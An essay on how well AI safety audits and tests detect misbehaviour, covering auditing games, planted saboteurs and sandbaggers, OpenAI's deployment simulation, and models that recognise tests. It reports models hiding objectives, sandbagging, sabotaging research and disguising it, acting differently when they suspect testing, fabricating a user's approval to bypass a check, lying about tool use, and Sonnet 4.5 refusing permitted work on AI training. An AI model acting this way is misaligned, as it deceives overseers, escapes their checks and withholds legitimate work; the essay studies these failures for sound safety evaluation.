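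How often the control misbehaves also matters. In Anthropic's simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the control was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat, and it attacked in 38 percent of runs. A model with that attack rate would have a less than 1 percent chance of getting through ten runs without attacking, while a model that attacked in 4 percent of runs would have about a two-thirds chance.

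### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden problem, and other people try to find it without knowing how the model was made. In an influential early game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. It added whatever the reward model supposedly scored highly, such as film recommendations or chocolate in recipes, and concealed why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

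An automated investigator did much worse on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13 percent of attempts. It often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Four independent agents would do about as well if someone always recognised the right answer among theirs, so running many copies of one investigator may add less than one would expect from their number.

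A method that works on one model can also fail on a similar one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the original game's model on top of a freely available one and trained it to resist questioning. They then tried two techniques that had revealed information in the original game. Making the model write the user's next message had worked in 1.2 percent of samples, and making it continue a text about "the assistant" had worked in 11.4 percent. In 100 samples of each, both now revealed almost nothing. The second technique's drop is too large to be luck, but the first technique may be no worse than before, since one that works 1.2 percent of the time would find nothing in 100 samples about 30 percent of the time.

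#### Fifty-six planted problems

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, and others are rare, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and set of tools, and counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

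| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
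| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The last two rows show that extra information can do harm. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

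How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then had a weaker form of training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

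Sensitivity also varies widely between behaviours, which a single figure doesn't show. Using only conversation, the investigator found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but undue deference to users in only 17 of 64. With the audit summaries, it found the excessive concern in 37 runs and the undue deference in 41.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so we can't put these figures directly into Kaur's formula. The investigator makes ten guesses about every model and would presumably do the same for a harmless one. If someone checked the guesses and cut the false alarm rate to 5 percent, a pass from an audit with 35.5 percent sensitivity would lower a 10 percent chance of a fault to 7.0 percent. At 58 percent sensitivity, that chance would fall to 4.7 percent.

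#### A test of Anthropic's own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what a developer does before release. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without that training. Anthropic's automated audit ran about 2,100 sessions on each of the five. A researcher who normally helps judge such audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

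The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged nearly all the sessions in which the other two committed sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of sessions. The researcher found those two by reading the sessions with the most worrying scores. The audit missed them partly because the experiment's two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of a released model.

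Catching all three saboteurs is a good start, but it is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37 percent. Passing both harmless models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that an audit catches more than 90 percent of saboteurs like these, testers would have to catch 29 in a row.

The result also covers only one kind of problem. Later in 2026, Anthropic's audit gave no warning of the reckless hacking by Mythos 5, which wasn't trying to sabotage anyone. Anthropic lists several conditions that its audit covers thinly, including work with other AI agents, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of a sandbox. Anthropic could measure each gap by planting a problem that appears only under that condition.

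#### When harmless models look guilty

Most of the errors in another game were false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare two models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and three harmless models with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The investigating team spent up to 160 hours on them and classified one of the five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one underperformer, and cleared the other underperformer.

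The investigators then had up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the underperformer they had missed, but still misclassified three of the five models. Their methods had mostly worked in a practice game with simpler models. Taylor and colleagues don't estimate a detection rate, because they had only ten models across both games and one investigating team. Still, a developer that used this team's verdict to choose which model to release would have picked the wrong one.

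### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

How much we learn from a positive control depends on how closely it resembles problems that arise by accident. Planted problems are probably easier to find. Researchers usually plant them with a small amount of extra training on one topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that this leaves readable traces inside the model. The saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and they sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to the company, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. People in a game also know roughly what they are looking for and that some of the models probably have a planted problem.

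But planted problems can also be harder to find. Researchers who know the tests can train a model specifically to get past them, as a malicious developer might, while an accidental fault hasn't been trained to evade them. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so investigators can't catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that came up with the plan by itself might write it down, but it might also adapt to the investigators, which a model with a fixed trained habit can't do.

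Researchers can avoid some of this argument by letting the problem develop during training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) started with a large Claude model that never made unauthorised attacks in their tests. They trained it on 80 sets of tasks from Anthropic's real training, all known to have loopholes that allowed cheating. Nobody taught the model to hack outsiders, but it later attacked third parties in simulations based on the incidents of that summer.

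The same model appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader or a reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found it very hard to tell from the normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong. I give this more weight than results from a model given a scripted goal of sabotage, because loopholes do occur in developers' real training. But it is only one model, and its training contained far more loopholes than a careful developer would knowingly allow. Researchers could also build the simulations that exposed it only because real incidents had already shown them what to simulate.

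Positive controls are better at discrediting a test than at proving that it works. An audit that misses an undisguised saboteur is too weak to rule out sabotage, but catching one is much weaker evidence that the audit would catch other faults. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay that proposes relying on many independent checks, recommends having people who know all of the checks try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. It treats failure to do so as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

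The essay, written before the incidents of 2026, also said there had been essentially no natural cases that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That may still be true of the four break-ins, since Anthropic's own tests had recorded them, but a test's sensitivity depends on what the testers notice.

Models that have already misbehaved in real use make good controls, and developers should keep them. For example, a revised audit that gives the released version of Mythos 5 a clean result has an obvious gap. But developers tend to build new tests from the incidents they know about, and a test will catch the incident it copies. For a fairer trial, developers would withhold the details of some incidents from the audit's designers, then check whether the audit flags the models involved.

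### Seeded bugs and overlapping searches

Software engineers faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding errors to a program on purpose to estimate how many real ones the testers had missed. Suppose an engineer plants 20 bugs, and testers find 15 of them (75 percent) along with 30 real ones. If they also found 75 percent of the real bugs, the program had 40 real bugs, of which 10 remain.

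The calculation fails if real bugs are harder or easier to find than planted ones. If the real bugs were half as likely to be found, the testers found only 37.5 percent of them. In that case, the program had 80 real bugs, and 50 remain.

Seeding is especially useful when testers find no real bugs, because the share of planted bugs they found helps estimate how many real ones they could have missed. If they found 15 of the 20 planted bugs, each real bug had about a 25 percent chance of escaping. Three would all escape less than 2 percent of the time, so the program probably has no more than two. If they found only five of the 20, there could easily be ten real bugs left, because all ten would escape about 6 percent of the time.

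Testers can also estimate what they missed without planting anything, by comparing two independent searches. Biologists count fish this way: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one tester finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's bugs, so we can guess that 15 is half of the total:

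estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different bugs, so about five remain.

This estimate is usually too optimistic, because some problems are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. For example, a system might have 100 problems, half of them easy to find and half hard. If each tester has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy problem and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one, each finds 50 problems on average, with 41 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 61. The testers have found 59 different problems, so they would conclude that about two remain, when 41 do.

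AuditBench suggests that differences this large are realistic. The investigator that could only converse with the models found a planted bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs on one group of models, compared with 60 of 64 runs for animal welfare. Two audits run by the same AI model would miss many of the same problems, so a large overlap between their findings would be poor evidence that they had found nearly everything.

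The same doubt applies to Anthropic's searches for break-ins. The first search found three incidents, and the wider second search found the same three and one more. The formula gives an estimate of four in total, with none left to find. But AI models did much of the reading in both searches, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents by the time it reported the second search. With numbers this small, one more incident would also change the estimate considerably.

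Overlap can help when a result is nearly clean, because two teams can compare their lists of minor problems. If both teams find nothing, the formula divides zero by zero, and testers need to use planted problems instead.

### How strong is the searcher?

A test's sensitivity also depends on who is looking. Anthropic saw this while training Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. AI models practise tasks in artificial settings called environments and receive a reward for success. If an environment has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic checks environments for loopholes before using them, but during this training run its staff noticed that some environments for operating a computer were rewarding destructive shortcuts. Some tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, which taught the model to guess one or get around the screen.

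Anthropic then examined every environment of this type and found that around half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The earlier checks had missed these loopholes partly because they used older, weaker models, which couldn't find some of the tricks that a newer model would discover. Anthropic had also improved its checks without rechecking the environments that had already passed.

The environments were never as clean as the checks suggested, but the problems the checks missed mattered more as the models in training became more capable. A developer that keeps an old clean result should record which model did the search. If the model being trained or tested is much stronger than that one, someone needs to search again.

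Weaker models found more of the loopholes when Anthropic gave them much more computation, along with suitable prompts and supporting software. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from computation alone or how many loopholes the weaker models still missed. Better tools and procedures similarly helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit many more software flaws in tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers call it *under-elicitation* when testers fail to draw out an ability that a model has.

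Testers can check whether they have searched hard enough by planting problems of varying difficulty and recording how many they find over time. They can't do this with real problems if the search finds none. If they find 12 of 20 planted problems on the first day, 16 by the second and 19 by the fourth, the extra days are still turning up problems, and a one-day search would have been too short. If they are stuck at 12 after a week, they probably need a different method or a stronger searcher.

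An older model also audited the released Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without the usual training to refuse conducted about 4,100 sessions, and Mythos 5 scored the results. Relying on an older model may be unavoidable, since a company's newest model is often its strongest, and using that model to audit itself would raise other doubts. But Anthropic could estimate how much an older auditor misses by repeating the audit with models it already understands. For example, it could have Claude Opus 4.8 audit the released version of Mythos 5, whose faults are now well documented, and count how many of those faults Opus 4.8 finds.

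## Does a clean test predict behaviour in real use?

Planting faults in a model shows how well an audit finds problems in the situations it covers, but not what the model will do in situations the audit never creates.

Suppose a coding assistant behaves well unless the computer's disk is full, in which case it deletes the user's files half the time to make room. If disks are full in 2 percent of real sessions, the assistant deletes files in 1 percent of them. The developer runs 10,000 test sessions on fresh virtual machines with almost empty disks, and the assistant never deletes anything. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound is correct for machines like these, but the failure rate in real use is more than 30 times the bound. Running another million sessions on almost empty disks would lower the bound without changing how often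 real users lose files.

In general,

real failure rate = c × (failure rate in situations like the test) + (1 − c) × (failure rate everywhere else)

where c is the share of real use that the test covers. Clean trials limit the failure rate in situations like the test, but the rate everywhere else could be anything up to 100 percent. In the example c is 98 percent, so the 10,000 sessions establish only that the assistant fails in less than about 2.03 percent of real sessions.

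To get a lower bound, a developer has to assume something about the untested situations. If failures are at most ten times as common there as in the tested situations, the bound falls to about 0.035 percent. In the example that assumption is badly wrong, and the developer could not tell from the test results.

A test that includes a situation in the wrong proportion is easier to correct than one that omits it. If the developer had filled the disks on half of the test machines, the assistant would have deleted files in about a quarter of the sessions. A developer who knew how rare full disks are in real use could then have calculated the true deletion rate of 1 percent.

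### Replaying real conversations

Developers are less likely to leave a situation out if they take their test situations from real use. OpenAI published a way of doing this, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after a message from the user.
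2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Researchers fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

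Williams and colleagues tried this with the reasoning versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or misreporting what a software tool returned. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

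The researchers could compare the simulation with an existing OpenAI test for nine kinds of forbidden content. That test, called Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Over three launches, the real rate of some kind of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the older test in 7 (54 percent).

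Three of the older test's six errors concern extremist content. When OpenAI tested four successive models with the challenging prompts, none produced any. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. Because the test found nothing each time, it couldn't register these changes, and Williams and colleagues count each one as a wrong prediction. Without these three cases, the simulation leads by only 9 out of 10 to 7 out of 10. The simulation was right on eight of the 14 smaller changes and the older test on nine, neither much better than chance.

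A forecast that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did slightly worse overall on a score that measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is weaker support for the simulation than it seems, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do. Still, the simulation can sometimes give developers advance warning of a change, which a forecast of no change can never do.

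The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
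| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The worst of the 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but presents the action as a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common in real use, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

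To find the source of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Any difference from its real rates had to come from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. A developer could run the same check on the older model before a launch and distrust the forecast in any category where the simulation gets that model's known rate wrong.

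Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April 2026, some weeks after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but those forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. The original forecasts beat the challenging prompts in seven of nine categories (p = 0.13). The final comparison has a p-value of 0.047, but by then the team had seen the outcomes and corrected a mistake, and they do not count the result as a confirmation.

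### What a million conversations can miss

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies. After the release, they audited a sample from about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds.

The threshold assumes that the audit detects any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new behaviours to find. A behaviour at the threshold would occur about 20 times on average, with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent. If the audit needed 20 cases to detect a behaviour, the threshold would rise to about 0.005 percent.

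The main evidence that the audit detects new behaviours comes from GPT-5.1. When the team later simulated that model's launch, the audit detected calculator hacking, the only important new misbehaviour they know of from the period. This is only one positive control, and it involved a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence about whether the audit would detect something subtle.

Rarer failures may not be in the sample at all. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of a million contains no case of it is

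(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations, and the developer would probably not have seen it beforehand. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of including one case. An audit that needs ten cases would require about 157 million for the same chance. OpenAI says the practical limit of its own experiments is about one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends red teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer.

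Old conversations also show only what people asked the old model to do. This caused fairly small errors for GPT-5.4, but people use one chat model much as they used the last. When a new model gains the ability to work alone for hours, users give it new tasks, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview, and no sample of earlier conversations will contain those tasks. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it can miss problems that develop over many turns. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the team's forecasts, but those forecasts covered misbehaviour in chat, where most of the tracked faults fit into one reply.

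### Agents and outside testers

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because what it does next depends on what its tools return. Running an unreleased model on live systems would also risk the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

The researchers measured realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. At first, this judge picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With the improved simulator, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5 percent of the time, so it could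 no longer tell the two apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for a model whose work is already on record. A newer agent may act differently from the original, which would make the record of the old session less useful to the simulator.

Outside testers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing them. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. For the three most recent models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three or less on average. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking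 in these old conversations, at about the rate seen in real use.

For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through a long task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That fits the contents of WildChat, where about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

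Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from several companies. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, which invents high-stakes situations to provoke deception and other serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Behaviour in everyday chats may predict behaviour under pressure, or Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. If the second explanation is right, a good overall score on a high-stakes audit may be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour.

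### Models that recognise a test

A test that covers the right situations can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged which it came from. Other monitors searched the tested model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about how it would be overseen or graded.

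| Source of transcript | Copy labels it a test | Model remarks on an alignment test | Model reasons about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all the traditional tests, including some not in the table, the copy recognised 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes about real use involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

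These figures show how much evaluation awareness could weaken an audit. A model might misbehave in 1 percent of the sessions it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests. If it recognises 99 percent of test sessions, it will misbehave in one test session out of 10,000, and an audit of 4,100 sessions has only about a one in three chance of catching it at least once. If it instead takes 5 percent of simulated conversations for tests, the same share as for real ones, an audit of 520 simulated conversations has a 99 percent chance of catching it.

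GPT-5.2 is not known to behave like that. The copy was asked a direct question, and a model that can answer such a question may never consider it while working. In the other columns, which are closer to what the model considers unprompted, the tests for scheming and reward hacking still differ from real use by a factor of at least 60. Another monitor judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions far more in these tests than in real use.

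Simulated use solves most of this problem for ordinary conversations, but few of them give a model the chance to do something terrible. To learn how it would handle that chance, testers usually have to invent a situation, which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

### Suspicion that a model doesn't mention

A model can treat a situation as a test without saying so in what it writes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a search for this, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one conversation, a simulated user of a credit union's assistant hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model wrote only about a person in distress, but the tool's description included the phrase "AI safety test scenario".

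After Anthropic removed audit scenarios that mentioned testing, the tool found unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29 percent of the remaining audit conversations. Of the individual turns in those conversations, 7.6 percent showed suspicion, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions inside the company, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3 percent) showed suspicion. The tool isn't fully reliable, since a second method of reading the model's internal activity agreed with it only weakly. Real work with higher stakes might also arouse more suspicion than these coding sessions did. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

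A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, so Anthropic tried to suppress it. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of similar prompts, one where an agent recognised a test and one where it didn't, and calculated the difference. They then subtracted some of this pattern from the model's activity during the audit. They did the same with patterns for being monitored and for behaving differently when watched. As a control, they used patterns unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

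Misaligned behaviour rose moderately when researchers suppressed the patterns linked to testing. Most of the increase came from the model helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. So the model's ordinary audit score was probably somewhat too favourable, especially on misuse, but the model's good behaviour didn't depend entirely on knowing that it was in a test.

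Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model and could suppress the patterns only slightly before the output began to degenerate, so some suspicion of being tested probably remained. Anthropic reports that the altered model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers left the older models' awareness of tests intact, which probably improved their scores, so the comparison may understate Mythos Preview's lead. Anthropic again reports finding unspoken evaluation awareness in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

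Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes nothing real is at stake may do harm it would otherwise avoid, which is one reason to doubt the high rates of severe harm in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a margin to every failure rate.

### Sabotage of safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Developers have particular reason to worry about such sabotage, because it could make later models less safe without anyone noticing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round of tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company.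 In some scenarios, its task was to make another model, which could be its own successor, less inclined to preserve itself.

A grading model flagged a few cases of sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly reasonable but less than ideal choices. The Opus 4.5 version and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, for example because they thought that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the researchers with their own work, once when asked to format text that described these scenarios. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens in real use, but they show that the refusals weren't just a product of the simulation.

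Souly and colleagues took unusual care to make their simulation realistic. They imitated the software of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the results with records of their own staff using it. The best model could distinguish simulated ordinary tasks from real use only 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models recognised the simulation much more often when it contained the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject.

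The distinction is useful because testers can fix a clumsy simulation but can't make a suspicious task less suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that such a task may not spoil the test, because models given the same task in real use would presumably also suspect a test and behave as they had in the simulation. This holds only if the real tasks look as suspicious as the simulated ones. They may not, because a company that worked on these subjects every day would surround its models with ordinary detail that a simulation lacks.

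In a later round, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on 297 scenarios. None of the four models started any sabotage, and the two newest almost never refused to help. If each scenario were an independent trial, the upper bound on each model's rate of starting sabotage in scenarios like these would be about 1 percent. The true bound is higher, because the institute built the scenarios by combining a limited set of research goals and methods.

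UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, and the tested model had to continue from there as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent and Opus 4.7 never. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview disguised what it was doing in 65 percent of the cases where it continued, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

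A model would rarely be in that position, although it might take over a task from another model that had misbehaved. These rates therefore don't predict how often models would commit sabotage in real use. They do make the clean result a little more informative, because they show that the graders can recognise sabotage. The early round had no confirmed cases to check the graders against.

The institute urges caution about the clean results because every model in the later round could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and the scenarios cover only part of what a research assistant might do. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of getting away with it. The results are decent evidence that a model doesn't sabotage safety work whenever it gets the chance, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a safe moment.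 A company would find a model that waits the hardest kind to catch by other means.

### The blind spots in Anthropic's audit

Anthropic's own audit is broader. Its roughly 4,100 sessions for Mythos 5.1 drew on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. According to Anthropic, the investigating model can now give the tested model real tools on isolated computers, and some sessions start from copies of the company's code or from records of real internal work. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model had begun to act recklessly.

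A judging model scores every transcript on several dozen scales, nearly always including scales unrelated to the transcript's subject. A conversation about personal finance, for example, also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. A low score for deception doesn't mean a model will deceive a correspondingly small share of customers.

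Anthropic lists seven blind spots:

- **Realism.** The scenarios are not a sample of real use, and may not unfold as real situations would.
- **Flaws in the test computers.** Small mistakes can reveal the test and change the model's behaviour.
- **Very long sessions.** A model may need many turns before it gives way to pressure. It may also act differently after software has condensed the earlier part of its session.
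- **Work with other agents.** The investigating model plays all the other agents, and real groups may behave differently.
- **Other languages.** Most sessions are in English.
- **After a jailbreak.** The audit checks whether users can break through a model's safeguards to misuse it, but not whether the model then becomes misaligned in subtler ways.
- **Impossible tasks.** The audit includes few tasks that a model can't finish without leaving its sandbox.

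Anthropic could close some of these gaps with more work, such as translating its scenarios or writing more tasks that have no permitted solution. Realism is harder to improve. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly so that the audit doesn't depend too much on a few situations, and because a transcript written by an older model may seem unnatural to a new one.

Some evidence suggests that the audit's comparisons carry over to real work. The audit rated Mythos 5.1 as better behaved than Mythos 5 overall, and Anthropic's internal monitoring suggested that the new model probably got around restrictions less often. The audit also found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass checks that require a person's approval, and the monitoring caught rare cases of this. In one, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job that was taking up computing power, and it made up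 a quotation from the user giving that approval. But these are only a few comparisons. Unlike OpenAI with its forecasts, Anthropic didn't measure how closely the audit's scores matched the rates in real use.

Before publishing the list, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review described the draft as accurate but noted that the list omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that its staff had mainly discussed behaviours so rare that they could not be described well from any feasible number of sessions. It regards this as a permanent limitation of behavioural tests, so it did not count it as a blind spot that a better audit might remove.

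## What may an organisation claim after a clean test?

Anthropic published the blind spots of its audit with the results, but readers still have to work out which conclusions the results support. Developers can make four different claims after a clean test, and they often fail to distinguish them in their reports.

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 sessions with a coding agent and never sees it delete a user's files. The table lists the claims the developer might make and what else must be true for each to hold.

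| Claim | What it needs besides the result |
|---|---|
| "We saw no deletions in 3,000 sessions." | Accurate records |
| "The agent deletes files in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions." | Independent sessions, a grader that recognises every deletion, and real sessions that resemble the tested ones |
| "The agent has no tendency to delete files." | A test that would have provoked the behaviour, and an agent that didn't behave better because it recognised a test |
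| "The risk is acceptable." | Estimates of how often people will use the agent, how much harm a deletion does and how much of it the safeguards prevent, plus a decision about how much harm is tolerable |

If the claim is about what the model can do, rather than what it tends to do, the developer also has to assume that nobody else could get the model to do more than its testers did.

Even a low failure rate doesn't make the risk acceptable if people use the agent often enough. But a developer could reasonably accept an agent that sometimes deletes files if every file has a backup.

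### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) is unusual in writing such premises out. It concerns the risk that the model, acting on its own, tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible", and bases the conclusion on four claims:

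1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
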